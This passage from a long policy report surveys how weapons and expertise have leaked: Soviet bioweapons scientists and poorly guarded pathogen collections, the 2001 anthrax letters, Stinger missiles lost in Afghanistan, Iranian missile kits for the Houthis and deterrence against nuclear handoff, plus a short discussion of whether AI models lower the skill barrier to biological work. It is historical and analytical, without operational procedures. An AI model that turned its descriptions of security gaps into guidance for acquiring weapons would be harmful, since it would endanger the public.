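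Iran is the only such country for which there is good evidence of recruitment. In 1998 the New York Times reported that Iranian visitors had offered former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month. Most refused, but Russian scientists told the paper that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. A later count found ten to twelve researchers, mostly from Academy of Sciences institutes that had not specialised in weapons. An Iranian opposition group, which had a motive to accuse the government, claimed that Russian experts were working for Iran's defence ministry. It remains unclear what the emigrants did in Iran.

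Some insiders approached potential buyers themselves. Igor Domaradskij, one of Biopreparat's founders, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he tried the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. Neither replied, and like Smirnov with his stolen uranium, he found no buyer.

The mass exodus of scientists that many predicted did not happen, partly because few Russians wanted to leave their families and live abroad, even for much better pay. Directors also protected senior staff by dismissing junior ones. Analysts then worried that scientists might work for foreign clients from home, by email or by selling copies of documents. That is plausible and would be much harder to notice than a move to Tehran, but the concern was based more on opportunity and motive than on known cases.

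### Samples and equipment

The best-described theft of a military pathogen took place in 1984, when Soviet security was at its tightest. A scientist named Anisimov had developed a drug-resistant strain at the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. To finish his doctorate, he took a sample with him when he was transferred to Obolensk. He denied it, but his culture carried a biochemical marker unique to the Sverdlovsk strain, and senior officials reportedly covered up the affair. The accounts in Vogel's *Pathogen Proliferation* and in *Issues in Science and Technology* both come from Domaradskij's memoir, so the story rests on one witness. The sample never left the weapons programme, but guards and secret police had failed to stop a trusted employee from taking it out of the laboratory.

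Custody of pathogens became much weaker after 1991. Vogel (2000) reported that US security experts thought the biological sites notably worse protected than Russia's civilian nuclear sites. One institute's guards kept out electricity company officials who had come to cut off the power over unpaid bills, and a Canadian television crew got into another institute without permission. Conditions were worse still in the anti-plague network, whose facilities were spread across 11 former Soviet republics. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2006), in *Plagued by Errors*, described broken alarms, collapsed fences and paper logs on open shelves. Most outsiders who broke in were drunk or looking for metal, and thieves had stripped barbed wire from the fences to sell as scrap. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also heard accounts of insiders stealing or trying to steal pathogens, but none had led to a known arrest because managers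 preferred to handle such cases without the police.

These stories cannot be checked. An inventory would not settle them, because pathogens grow, so a thief can take a small sample and leave the collection as large as before. Vogel found that laboratories had great difficulty tracking cultures once staff had taken them out of storage for research. Radiation detectors, which might have caught Smirnov, cannot detect pathogens.

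The most serious allegation came from a leaked 1994 US intelligence report, which stated that Russia had sent smallpox strains to Iraq and North Korea. Vogel pointed out that both countries might instead have kept their own stocks from before vaccination wiped out the disease. By 2005 the US intelligence community did not believe any transfer had taken place. Vogel found no confirmed case of terrorists obtaining pathogens from the former Soviet programme, with or without the help of its scientists.

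The equipment deal that caused the most alarm came to light in 1997, when United Nations inspectors in Iraq found a document recording a 1995 agreement with an official Russian delegation for a large fermentation vessel. Iraq said it would use the vessel to make animal feed, which had also been the cover story for one of its weapons plants before 1991. It is not known whether Russia delivered the vessel. Because the delegation was official, the sale would count as one state supplying another, not as a leak.

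The documented losses of equipment to private hands were more modest. After Russian forces abandoned their open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, in 1992, local people crossed over to take what was left. The company that inherited the Stepnogorsk plant sold unused equipment to pay its debts. Bozheyeva and colleagues do not trace any weapon to equipment from either site.

Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place" from the Soviet programme. The word "apparently" is needed because Western visitors saw the Biopreparat sites but have never been admitted to the three main military laboratories, and because a successful sale, like one of uranium, might stay hidden. Still, people had by then been looking for more than twenty years and had found much less than the conditions of the 1990s had given reason to expect.

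### Why know-how spreads poorly

One explanation is that biological weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, studied a former production site in Kazakhstan. She concluded that money, recipes, equipment and buildings could not produce a militarily useful weapon without the accumulated experience of the people who had done the work.

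The history of Stepnogorsk fits her argument. When the Soviet authorities wanted the plant to take over anthrax work from Sverdlovsk in the 1980s, they already had all the documents, but they still moved core specialists and equipment there between 1984 and 1987. More staff came from a third military institute, at Kirov. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that Soviet researchers took about five years to move weapons from the laboratory to large-scale production, and that this required large teams that included the scientists who had developed the original strains. Another project occupied three institutes for 20 years.

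Civilian scientists also have trouble transferring laboratory skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye interviewed staff at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American laboratory that in 2010 announced a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. One scientist there sat beside the team's expert and did the same procedure with the same materials, but got 20 successes, while the expert got about 2,000. Vogel describes a researcher who, after six years in a New York laboratory, could not repeat his own work when he returned to Belgium.

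Secrecy also meant that an emigrating scientist knew only part of a process that had needed several institutes. The National Research Council notes that the Soviet programme compartmentalised its research both between and within institutes, and many anti-plague scientists did not know that the military was using their results. To reproduce the process, a buyer would have had to recruit a team with the right mix of skills, then give it a site and years of steady support.

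However, documents can be very useful to someone who already has laboratories. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet programme gained from books by an American wartime scientist and from reports that the US Defense Department had carelessly published. The argument about teams and factories applies best to weapons meant for war. The National Research Council warned in 2007 that a terrorist attack would need far fewer facilities and people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related point about the anti-plague specialists, who were used to working in harsh conditions with simple equipment. Their skills would transfer more easily than those of a production engineer from Stepnogorsk.

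### Whether modern tools remove the barrier

Some biologists have set out to make such skills unnecessary. Synthetic biology, a field that emerged around 2000, aims to make living things easier to engineer, with standard parts and methods that anyone can follow. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an article that called this "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". If the effort succeeds, it will remove one of the main obstacles to biological weapons. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) counters that policymakers have come to take this account for granted, and treats the expected "de-skilling" as one of several myths. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), argued that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

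Two recent studies give mixed evidence on how much AI can help with laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested AI models and expert virologists on diagnosing problems in laboratory work, a skill newcomers usually learn from a supervisor. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly, while the virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

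The two results are compatible, because a model can supply advice that an expert could put into words, but a novice still has to carry it out by hand. Neither study measured how much AI helps a trained scientist who lacks colleagues. The Soviet record makes that case the most relevant, since an emigrant's main handicap was the missing team. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Vogel's work remains a good explanation of why so little leaked in the 1990s, but it is a weaker guide to the next decade.

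### Aum Shinrikyo as a buyer

Most of the evidence so far concerns sellers, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, shows what a determined buyer could do. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in 1995 that the cult claimed assets of more than $1 billion and had some 30,000 followers in Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, who foretold an apocalyptic war, visited Moscow in 1992 and met senior politicians. The cult bought a Russian military-type helicopter and acquired a Kalashnikov rifle and plans from which it hoped to make a thousand more. A senior member's notebooks included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead.

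Aum Shinrikyo obtained no warhead, and there is no sign that it got a pathogen from the Soviet programme. A former member testified that the cult had paid a senior Russian official for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. The official denied this, and it remains unproven. Aum had its own trained chemists and did make sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

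Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed completely. The group released what it believed to be anthrax in Tokyo several times and harmed nobody. Vogel attributes much of the failure to the group having acquired a vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease. She argues that this shows why custody of the Soviet collections mattered, because they held the most dangerous strains known and would have been very valuable to a group that had money and laboratories but the wrong organism. She also cites a study of bioterrorism incidents which found that nearly all the pathogens involved had come from culture collections, even though many of the perpetrators could have found their own.

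It is unclear how much a better strain would have helped Aum, because on the tacit-knowledge account the cult would still have faced other obstacles. Aum's case shows that wealth and access to Russian officials during the worst years of the Soviet collapse were not enough to buy a biological weapon. The cult obtained only conventional arms, which many people in Russia were selling.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

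A laboratory insider may not need to obtain expertise or pathogens from elsewhere. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped investigators analyse the evidence. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial.

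The FBI's scientific evidence was mainly genetic. It matched the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care, to which more than 100 other people had also had access. The FBI said it had ruled out the others by ordinary detective work. At the bureau's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the science. Its report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, and that the science alone could not establish the anthrax's source. The committee did not assess the rest of the case, such as Ivins's unexplained nights alone in the laboratory, so its finding does not settle whether he was guilty.

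If the FBI was right, this is the most harmful known leak from a state's biological laboratories, and the chain of steps described at the start was very short because the holder already had the skill and needed no smuggler or buyer. Fences and border checks could not have prevented the leak. Inventory records did not reveal the theft either. When the Fort Detrick institute stopped most of its work in 2009 to count its stocks, it found more than 9,200 samples that were not in its database, many of them left behind by researchers who had moved on.

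Before the anthrax letters, American laboratories had to register when they shipped or received the most dangerous pathogens, but not when they only kept them. A 2002 law required them to register their holdings, and required the FBI to check everyone with access against criminal, immigration and other records. These checks would not have stopped Ivins, who had a clean record and a security clearance. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists that had reviewed his medical files concluded that the Army could have learned of his disqualifying history if it had asked. Rules issued in 2012 require laboratories holding any of a short list of the most dangerous agents to assess whether a person is suitable before granting access, and to keep watching for signs of trouble afterwards.

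Such screening depends on colleagues being willing to report one another and on researchers accepting questions about their mental health. There is no good way to measure how many thefts it has prevented. It does at least address the risk from insiders, who defeated every other safeguard at Sverdlovsk and, according to the FBI, at Fort Detrick.

### Grants for scientists

Western governments first responded in the former Soviet Union by paying weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded by the United States, the European Union, Japan, Russia and others, paid them about $400 to $700 a month. That was well below Iran's reported offer but several times a normal salary, and scientists did not have to move abroad. The centre initially gave priority to nuclear and missile specialists. Only 4 percent of its projects involved former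 biological weapons scientists in 1996, rising to about 15 percent in 1998.

The money visibly helped some institutes. At Lyubuchany, near Moscow, a $1 million grant and other foreign support raised pay to between $400 and $600 a month, and specialists who had left began to return. At Stepnogorsk, however, a $5.8 million joint venture between an American firm and the plant's new company to make medicines collapsed after the local utility cut off services over unpaid bills. Bozheyeva and colleagues also complained that the Moscow centre was still evaluating projects scientists had proposed three years earlier.

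It is harder to say whether the grants kept anyone from selling their knowledge. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, found no evidence that the programmes were effective. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Survey answers may not match the decisions scientists would make about a real job, and the institutes that won grants may have had better prospects anyway. Even so, the survey is the most direct evidence available that the grants worked as intended.

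### Locks and consolidation

By 2000, Vogel reports, the United States had spent almost $500 million protecting nuclear material in the former Soviet Union under Nunn-Lugar and related programmes, but had only just agreed to physical security upgrades at the Vector and Obolensk institutes. Fences, sensors and surveillance were to cost $1 million to $1.5 million at each site, and a system for tracking pathogens up to $3 million more. Vector's managers had agreed to the upgrades after visiting a Russian nuclear centre where American-funded work was under way. Vogel doubted whether the institutes could afford to maintain the equipment, and cameras would not work during power cuts.

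She also favoured moving smaller collections to a few well-guarded sites or destroying them, which would leave fewer to guard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that the anti-plague stations had to collect and keep samples in order to find natural outbreaks. Lack of money had already cut their monitoring by 60 percent since 1992, and closing them would leave more outbreaks unnoticed. She wanted protection suited to each site, with strong security at the central institutes and lockable refrigerators and better vehicles at the field stations. When she wrote in 2006, American upgrades covered three anti-plague institutes in a network of more than 80 facilities.

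As a compromise, Kazakhstan planned to keep all its dangerous pathogens at the central institute in Almaty and give regional stations harmless substitutes for research. This meant more frequent shipments from the field, and samples are easy to lose in transit.

By the time the National Research Council reviewed the US programme in 2007, more than a dozen important Biopreparat laboratories and plants had become largely open to foreign visitors and turned to peaceful work. The programme had also secured many of their collections. The council reported one case in which such measures appear to have stopped a theft. According to the US State Department, US-installed security systems foiled an attempt in May 2007 on the pathogen collection of Indonesia's central animal health laboratory. The council did not say who made the attempt. It also stressed personal contact, arguing that scientists who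 work together for years are more likely to notice when a colleague or an institute changes course.

That contact has since largely ended in Russia. Moscow withdrew from the science centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Russia has not consolidated its pathogen collections. American-funded work continued in other former Soviet republics, but Russia has made accusations about it. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it.

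The military laboratories remain the largest gap in what outsiders know. The National Research Council knew of no evidence in 2007 that illegal work had continued after 1992, though it acknowledged that others still had concerns. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, was more worried. He noted that the government under Vladimir Putin had retracted Yeltsin's admission and now maintained that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. He presumed that the military institutes still held the strains the programme had developed. Outsiders do not know how well the institutes guard those strains or how they screen the people who work with them.

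## Missiles and other arms given to proxy forces

Governments also give weapons to armed groups on purpose, which lets a state hurt a rival without sending its own troops or admitting that it has joined the war. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States wanted to make the occupation difficult without sending American soldiers to fight another nuclear power. The CIA therefore armed the Afghan resistance fighters, known as the mujahideen, and had spent about $1.7 billion on them by September 1987.

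A state that arms a proxy in secret gives up most of its control. The arms usually pass through a neighbouring country, whose officers take charge of them. The supplier cannot easily send inspectors into a war it denies having joined, and it has good reason to avoid records that might expose it. Its remaining influence comes from the promise of the next delivery, so it fades once deliveries stop.

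### Pakistan's control of the supply line

The CIA could reach the mujahideen only through Pakistan, then under the military ruler Mohammad Zia ul-Haq. *The CIA's leaking pipeline*, a Philadelphia Inquirer investigation from early 1988, reports that Zia demanded control of the weapons as soon as they landed. His military intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), then moved them to the border city of Peshawar, with very few Americans watching, and chose which weapons each Afghan party received. Western diplomats said it favoured the most radical and anti-Western parties.

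Weapons meant for Afghan fighters disappeared at each handover. Pakistani officers demanded bribes or a share of the shipments, according to *Arms for Rebels Siphoned Off*, a press report kept in the CIA's archive, and Afghan party leaders sold weapons for cash and cars. In one case the CIA set aside $50 million for 40 anti-aircraft guns, of which 11 reached the fighters. CIA officials told Congress in 1986 that perhaps 20 percent of the arms were going astray, while the National Security Agency put the loss at up to 30 percent. Stansfield Turner, who headed the CIA when the supply line opened, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he would not be surprised if only 20 percent got through. Estimates this far apart suggest that nobody was keeping count of the weapons. The CIA refused congressional requests for an audit, saying it had to keep the operation secret.

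In *Finders Keepers*, a master's thesis on American military aid, Flanagan (2023) argues that leaks are most likely when a state backs a movement split into factions with different goals. The supplier then knows little about who holds the weapons and relies on unstable governments to keep track of them. The Afghan supply line fits this description well. But American weapons leaked in all three wars she compares (Afghanistan in the 1980s, Afghanistan after 2001, and Iraq), so her cases cannot show that arming a united movement would be safer.

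### Where the Stingers went

In the early years the CIA bought most of the arms in countries such as China and Egypt, which helped to hide who was paying. The Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, made the supplier obvious. A 2001 Slate account says the CIA opposed sending Stingers because it feared Soviet retaliation against Pakistan, but supporters in Congress prevailed and the first missiles arrived in 1986. They proved effective, and by that December United Nations officials estimated that the mujahideen were destroying one Soviet aircraft a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*.

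Within a year, some of the missiles had reached Iran. In the summer of 1987, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, obtained at least 12 Stingers and their launchers from a group loyal to Yunis Khalis, a mujahideen leader. Khalis said the Iranians had stolen them, while unconfirmed reports from Afghanistan said they were sold for $1 million. In a third version, reported by Slate, the Guards ambushed a convoy and took several dozen. American officials knew of the loss by July but did not disclose it until October, after an Iranian gunboat had fired a Stinger at American helicopters in the Persian Gulf. Hamid Gul, who took over the ISI that year, was quoted by Iran Times as saying that the affair was the first file on his desk. Zia wrote to Iranian officials asking for the missiles back, but Iran kept them.

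Pakistan also took a share of the Stingers, and in late 1991 American intelligence officials reported that it had supplied some to China (Los Angeles Times, 1992). According to Slate, Chinese engineers used one to develop their own version. Stingers also reportedly reached rebels in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria, although the evidence for individual transfers is often weak. Witnesses to an attack may see a missile but be unable to identify its type.

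By then the United States had lost most of its leverage. American aid stopped in December 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, according to Coll's *Ghost Wars*, a history of the CIA in Afghanistan. By September 1996 the CIA had no station in Afghanistan, and the country was no longer an official priority for its station in Pakistan. The few agents it still paid inside Afghanistan were looking for a man who had shot CIA employees outside the agency's headquarters.

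The number of missing Stingers has never been clear, because estimating it means subtracting the missiles fired, recovered and diverted from the number sent, and none of these figures is public. Slate puts the number sent at 1,000 and the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2005) puts it at 2,000, while some other estimates are higher. The 1992 Los Angeles Times editorial *On Stinger Trail* complained that officials would not say how many they had sent and did not know how many the guerrillas had fired.

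The published figures for Stingers are inconsistent. Iran Times cites news reports that the CIA supplied 1,200 and that the mujahideen fired only about 180 before the Soviet withdrawal in 1989. That leaves about 1,000, but reports after 2001 put the number missing at about 200. Missiles that ended up in Iran or Pakistan, or were used in later fighting, account for some of the difference, but probably not for 800 unless the CIA recovered far more than most accounts suggest. The figure of 200 is better read as a guess at how many remained in Afghanistan than as a count of all that went missing.

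### Buying the missiles back

The CIA's missile buyback began with about $10 million in 1990, and Slate describes a $65 million programme from 1993, run with help from Pakistani intelligence. The $65 million was about twice the cost of the original 1,000 missiles, which implies that they cost roughly $32,000 each. The agency offered at least $100,000 per missile, and possibly up to $200,000. At $100,000 each, $65 million would have bought 650 missiles.

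Before the larger programme started, dealers in a Pakistani border town said that Stingers had been selling for about $80,000 since the mid-1980s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*, from January 1992. *26 Stingers retrieved, 200 still missing*, published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn after the American invasion of 2001, gives a lower early price of $65,000, including the middleman's commission, and says it had since risen to $120,000. Both reports rely on people in the trade, who had an interest in talking prices up, but they suggest that a black market existed before the CIA entered it and that prices rose afterwards.

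A buyback programme that takes every missile on offer sets a minimum price, because owners have no reason to accept less from anyone else. Owners who expect the offer to rise may also hold on to their missiles. Alan Kuperman, who wrote a history of the Stinger transfer, told Slate that the offers were high enough for sellers to use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons. One advantage of a higher price is that terrorist groups must also pay it. Whether that outweighs the harm depends on how many missiles the programme takes off the market.

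No public total exists for the number of Stingers recovered. A former intelligence officer familiar with the programme called it an abysmal failure, and an arms specialist told RFE/RL of rumours that very few Stingers came back. Other types of missile did turn up, and the same specialist described a farmer who arrived with a handcart full of them and drove away in an expensive car. After 2001, Dawn counted 26 Stingers retrieved, and a United Nations disarmament programme had collected four by January 2005.

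That month the Afghan intelligence service began its own buyback. Associated Press' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles* reports that the service would pay for missiles whether or not they worked. This spared officials from testing each one, but it also made the offer most attractive to owners whose missiles no longer worked, so the first ones sold may have been the least dangerous.

Age also reduces the danger, though sources disagree about how much. In 2001 military and intelligence sources told reporters that a Stinger's battery lasts four or five years, which would have made the Taliban's missiles useless. A declassified Pentagon document that Kuperman obtained gives a shelf life of at least ten years. Clifford Beal, the editor of a defence magazine, told the Los Angeles Times that American officials had tested some of the recovered missiles and found that they still worked, and other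 analysts said the batteries were easy to replace. At the time, US intelligence estimated that the Taliban held about 100 Stingers. By January 2005 none had brought down an American aircraft in Afghanistan, according to RFE/RL. Dead batteries may be part of the reason, but American aircraft also carried decoys and often flew at night, which made them harder to hit, so the missiles had not necessarily all failed.

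### What American auditors could not count

Congress's auditors found that records of the Stingers the United States kept or sold openly were no better than records of the ones it secretly gave away in Afghanistan.

GAO's *Inventory Management* (1994) found that counts of shoulder-fired missiles at American military storage sites differed from the official records by thousands. GAO could not account for 40 Stingers shipped to the Middle East for the 1991 Gulf War. The armed forces had no system for tracking each missile by serial number from the factory until it was fired, sold or destroyed. Without such tracking, a total can look right even when one site has lost a missile and another has counted one twice, and investigators who find a missile on the black market cannot easily tell which site it came from. GAO confirmed no thefts but said that poor records made them almost impossible to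 detect. The Navy and Marine Corps were already taking an inventory by serial number, and the Army was working on a system to do the same.

Ten years later the auditors examined Stingers sold to foreign governments. American law and the sales contracts gave the Defense Department the right to inspect these missiles every year, a right it never had in Afghanistan. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) found that the department did not know how many it had sold. Army records showed 7,551 missiles exported since 1982, while another military office's database showed 8,331. The Army had no record of any going to Egypt, but the database listed 89. Staff overseas had lost or misfiled many of the shipping papers and had probably thrown others away during a drive to cut paperwork in the 1990s.

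The inspections had weaknesses too. In 1998 the department cut its annual checks from all of the missiles to 5 percent of them, because the buyers were already counting their own stock twice a year. It restored full inspections in June 2003. Inspectors in one country opened the cases to read the numbers on the missiles, while those in another read only the numbers on the outside, which would not reveal an empty case. The department promised GAO a central database by October 2004, along with record-keeping rules and checklists for inspectors.

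The 2004 audit also shows how much cheaper it is to remove a missile before it leaks. After terrorists fired at an airliner leaving Mombasa in 2002, the United States pressed other governments to give up surplus MANPADS. By May 2004 those governments had destroyed 8,155. The State Department had contributed about $200,000, which was roughly $25 per missile and about the price of two Stingers on the black market. The full cost was higher because NATO-led troops did the work in Bosnia, which gave up nearly 6,000.

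### Iran's supply to Hezbollah and the Houthis

Washington wanted its missiles back when the war ended, but Iran does not expect Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement it has armed since the 1980s, or the Houthis, who rule north-western Yemen, to return theirs. It wants groups that can threaten its enemies for years, so it also teaches them to assemble and maintain what it sends. Iran has repeatedly denied arming the Houthis, and a United Nations panel that found Iranian-type weapons in Houthi possession did not say whether the Iranian government had delivered them directly, according to Levant News' *Yemen’s Houthi militia in possession of new arms*.

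The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* (2026) traces how the weapons the Houthis receive have changed. Hezbollah advisers began working with the Houthis around 2006. When the Houthis took Yemen's capital in 2014, their best weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, but the takeover gave them the army's arsenal, including Scud ballistic missiles. They had probably used up the Scuds by mid-2017 and switched to Iranian-designed missiles and drones. Iran and Hezbollah sent advisers to Yemen, and Houthi fighters went to Iran and Lebanon for training.

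Since then the group has imported more and more of its weapons in pieces. In the researchers' database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures, parts and raw materials made up about 35 percent of recorded interdictions by 2020 and more than 80 percent of the items seized in 2024 and 2025. Part of the recent jump may reflect where the authorities were looking, since American sanctions and Israeli strikes in 2025 pushed container traffic towards the government-held port of Aden, where officials found much of the factory equipment. Seizures are also a poor guide to the most advanced weapons. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but their opponents have captured only five ballistic missile motors.

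Conflict Armament Research's *Powering the Houthis* (2026) provides the best physical evidence. It examines more than 800 missile and drone components that forces in the Red Sea seized in 2024 and 2025. Many came from a boat carrying about 750 tonnes of munitions and equipment that Yemeni government allies stopped in June 2025. Investigators linked its cargo to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missiles. Coded labels showed which missile each part belonged to, probably to guide assembly. The labels used Iranian names, such as "358" for an anti-aircraft missile that the Houthis call Saqr, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rob Hunter-Perkins, who co-wrote the study, called the shipments "DIY kits" and told The National that sending weapons in this form makes them harder to detect (*Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran*, 2026).

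The labels suggest that the Houthis still depend on Iran, but also that people in Yemen can assemble missiles. Conflict Armament Research's earlier report, *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen*, similarly describes drones with consecutive serial numbers and industrially made parts, which an outside supplier had sent for further assembly.

Only 5 percent of the components could be linked to Iranian production. The rest carried the brands of companies from at least 15 other countries and territories, including the United States, Germany and China. A brand on a circuit board shows where a company has its headquarters, not who bought the board or put it into the missile, so the low share does not mean that Iran matters little. Some of the parts were also counterfeit. The figure does show that Iran relies on foreign electronics, which it has obtained despite years of sanctions,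 including some made within the previous two years.

Ageing parts offer much less protection here than they did with the Stinger, because a group that receives fresh components and knows how to fit them can replace a dead battery or a worn-out motor. The Houthis can now make missile bodies, fuel and explosives, according to The Century Foundation, but they still depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems and motors. This gives Tehran a limited hold over its proxy, of a kind that Washington lost in Afghanistan. The Houthis played only a small part in Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, The National notes, despite all the weapons Iran had supplied.

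The Houthis have also become a source of leaks. They have so many rifles that they reportedly sell the surplus in Somalia. In 2021, researchers found two rifles on sale there with serial numbers close to those in a batch that the US Navy had seized that May. Iraqi militias have paraded a type of drone, too, that the Houthis were the first to build and use.

### Rationing missiles in Syria

The United States tried to avoid repeating its experience with the Stinger when it armed rebels fighting the Syrian government. It refused their requests for MANPADS and from 2014 approved the supply of TOWs, American anti-tank missiles, many of them from Saudi stocks. A TOW can destroy a tank but is of little use against an airliner, because it is heavy, is fired from a tripod and requires the gunner to keep the target in the sight until it hits.

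American and allied officers vetted the rebel groups and gave each a few missiles at a time through operations rooms in Turkey and Jordan. Rebels said they had to film each launch and return the empty tube before they could get more. The tube is better evidence than the film, because the same launch can be filmed twice. Rationing also limits the loss, since a commander who sells his missiles has only a few to sell and gives up all later deliveries. The Afghan parties, which received weapons in bulk from the ISI, risked much less by selling some.

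The arrangement held up fairly well while the groups survived and kept receiving missiles. Rebels posted hundreds of launch videos, and few reports emerged of groups selling TOWs. This is weaker evidence than an audit, since careful sellers would have hidden their sales, but Washington never published one.

Missiles were harder to protect when a group was defeated. In early 2015 Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, destroyed Harakat Hazm, one of the first groups to receive TOWs, and displayed missiles that it said it had captured. The threat of cutting off supplies could not deter Nusra, which had never received any. Because the missiles came in small batches, the loss was limited to what Hazm had in store, whereas rifles and rockets bought for other Syrian rebels reached Islamic State in larger numbers. After Washington ended the programme in 2017, it could no longer threaten to cut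 off the surviving groups' supplies.

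## Why states have rarely given proxies nuclear, biological or chemical weapons

There is no confirmed case of a state giving an armed group a nuclear or biological weapon, though states have given armed groups advanced conventional ones. Iran sends the Houthis missiles in kit form, and the United States gave the mujahideen one of its best anti-aircraft weapons. The chemical record is less clear. The US State Department has formally accused Iran of an undeclared transfer of chemical weapons to Libya during Libya's war with Chad between 1978 and 1987, according to Iran Watch's *Compliance With the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2022). That alleged transfer was between governments, so it was not a leak to a non-state actor. More recent accusations concern militias, and Iran disputes them.

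In the 1960s, some people worried that communists backed by Beijing might smuggle a nuclear device into the United States (Leah 2013, *Article Review 25*). Analysts concluded that China would not risk nuclear retaliation. The fear that a state would arm a proxy in this way also helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### The argument from retaliation

Two American political scientists turned that old conclusion into a full argument. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, reason as follows:

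1. A leader would use terrorists to deliver a bomb only in order to stay anonymous. One who did not fear retaliation could attack directly.
2. After a very deadly attack, the victim usually finds out which group was responsible.
3. The group's identity points to its sponsor, because few groups have several sponsors and very few sponsors have nuclear material.
4. A sponsor would therefore face the same retaliation as if it had used the weapon itself.

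A simple calculation, which is not in their article, shows how the chance of being traced affects a leader's choice. Let B be what the leader hopes to gain from the attack, C the loss from retaliation, and p the chance that the victim traces the weapon to the sponsor. A direct attack is worthwhile only if B is greater than C. Giving the weapon to a proxy is worthwhile if B is greater than p × C, so a leader deterred from attacking directly might still be tempted if p is low enough. If the loss would be ten times the gain, p would have to be below 10 percent.

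The same calculation explains why sponsors give proxies missiles so readily. Investigators regularly trace Houthi weapons to Iran, so p is close to one, but for years the consequences were mild enough for Iran to carry on. Being found out does not deter a sponsor unless the punishment is severe. Leah thought Lieber and Press should have asked what deters states from handing over other kinds of arms, and the severity of punishment is probably a large part of the answer.

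Sponsors also hold back because they could lose control of the group, even if they are never caught. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) explains that even a trusted group might reveal where the bomb came from or choose a different target. Leah adds that a nuclear weapon would give a group power and status that its sponsor could no longer regulate, whereas limited conventional arms keep it dependent. Washington's main hold over the Afghan parties was their need for the next delivery, and a group that already had a nuclear bomb would need such deliveries much less.

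### What the attribution figures measure

Lieber and Press tested their claim about identifying the attackers on more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, drawn from the Global Terrorism Database. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), they found that the perpetrator was identified in 40 percent of attacks that killed four people or fewer and 73 percent of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally, the rate was 97 percent (36 of 37).

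Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample. If the true rate were only 86 percent, a result at least as good as 36 out of 37 would still occur about one time in forty. The figures therefore cannot rule out a one-in-seven chance of escape, though few leaders would risk their country for a chance that small.

A more serious difficulty is that the attributions themselves may be unreliable. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2016), the database relies on media reports and other public sources, so its attributions can be no firmer than those sources. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) calls the process "frequently uncertain". Many groups also claim their attacks because they want the credit. A group on a secret mission for a sponsor would keep quiet, so the attribution rate for ordinary attacks probably overstates the chance of identifying it.

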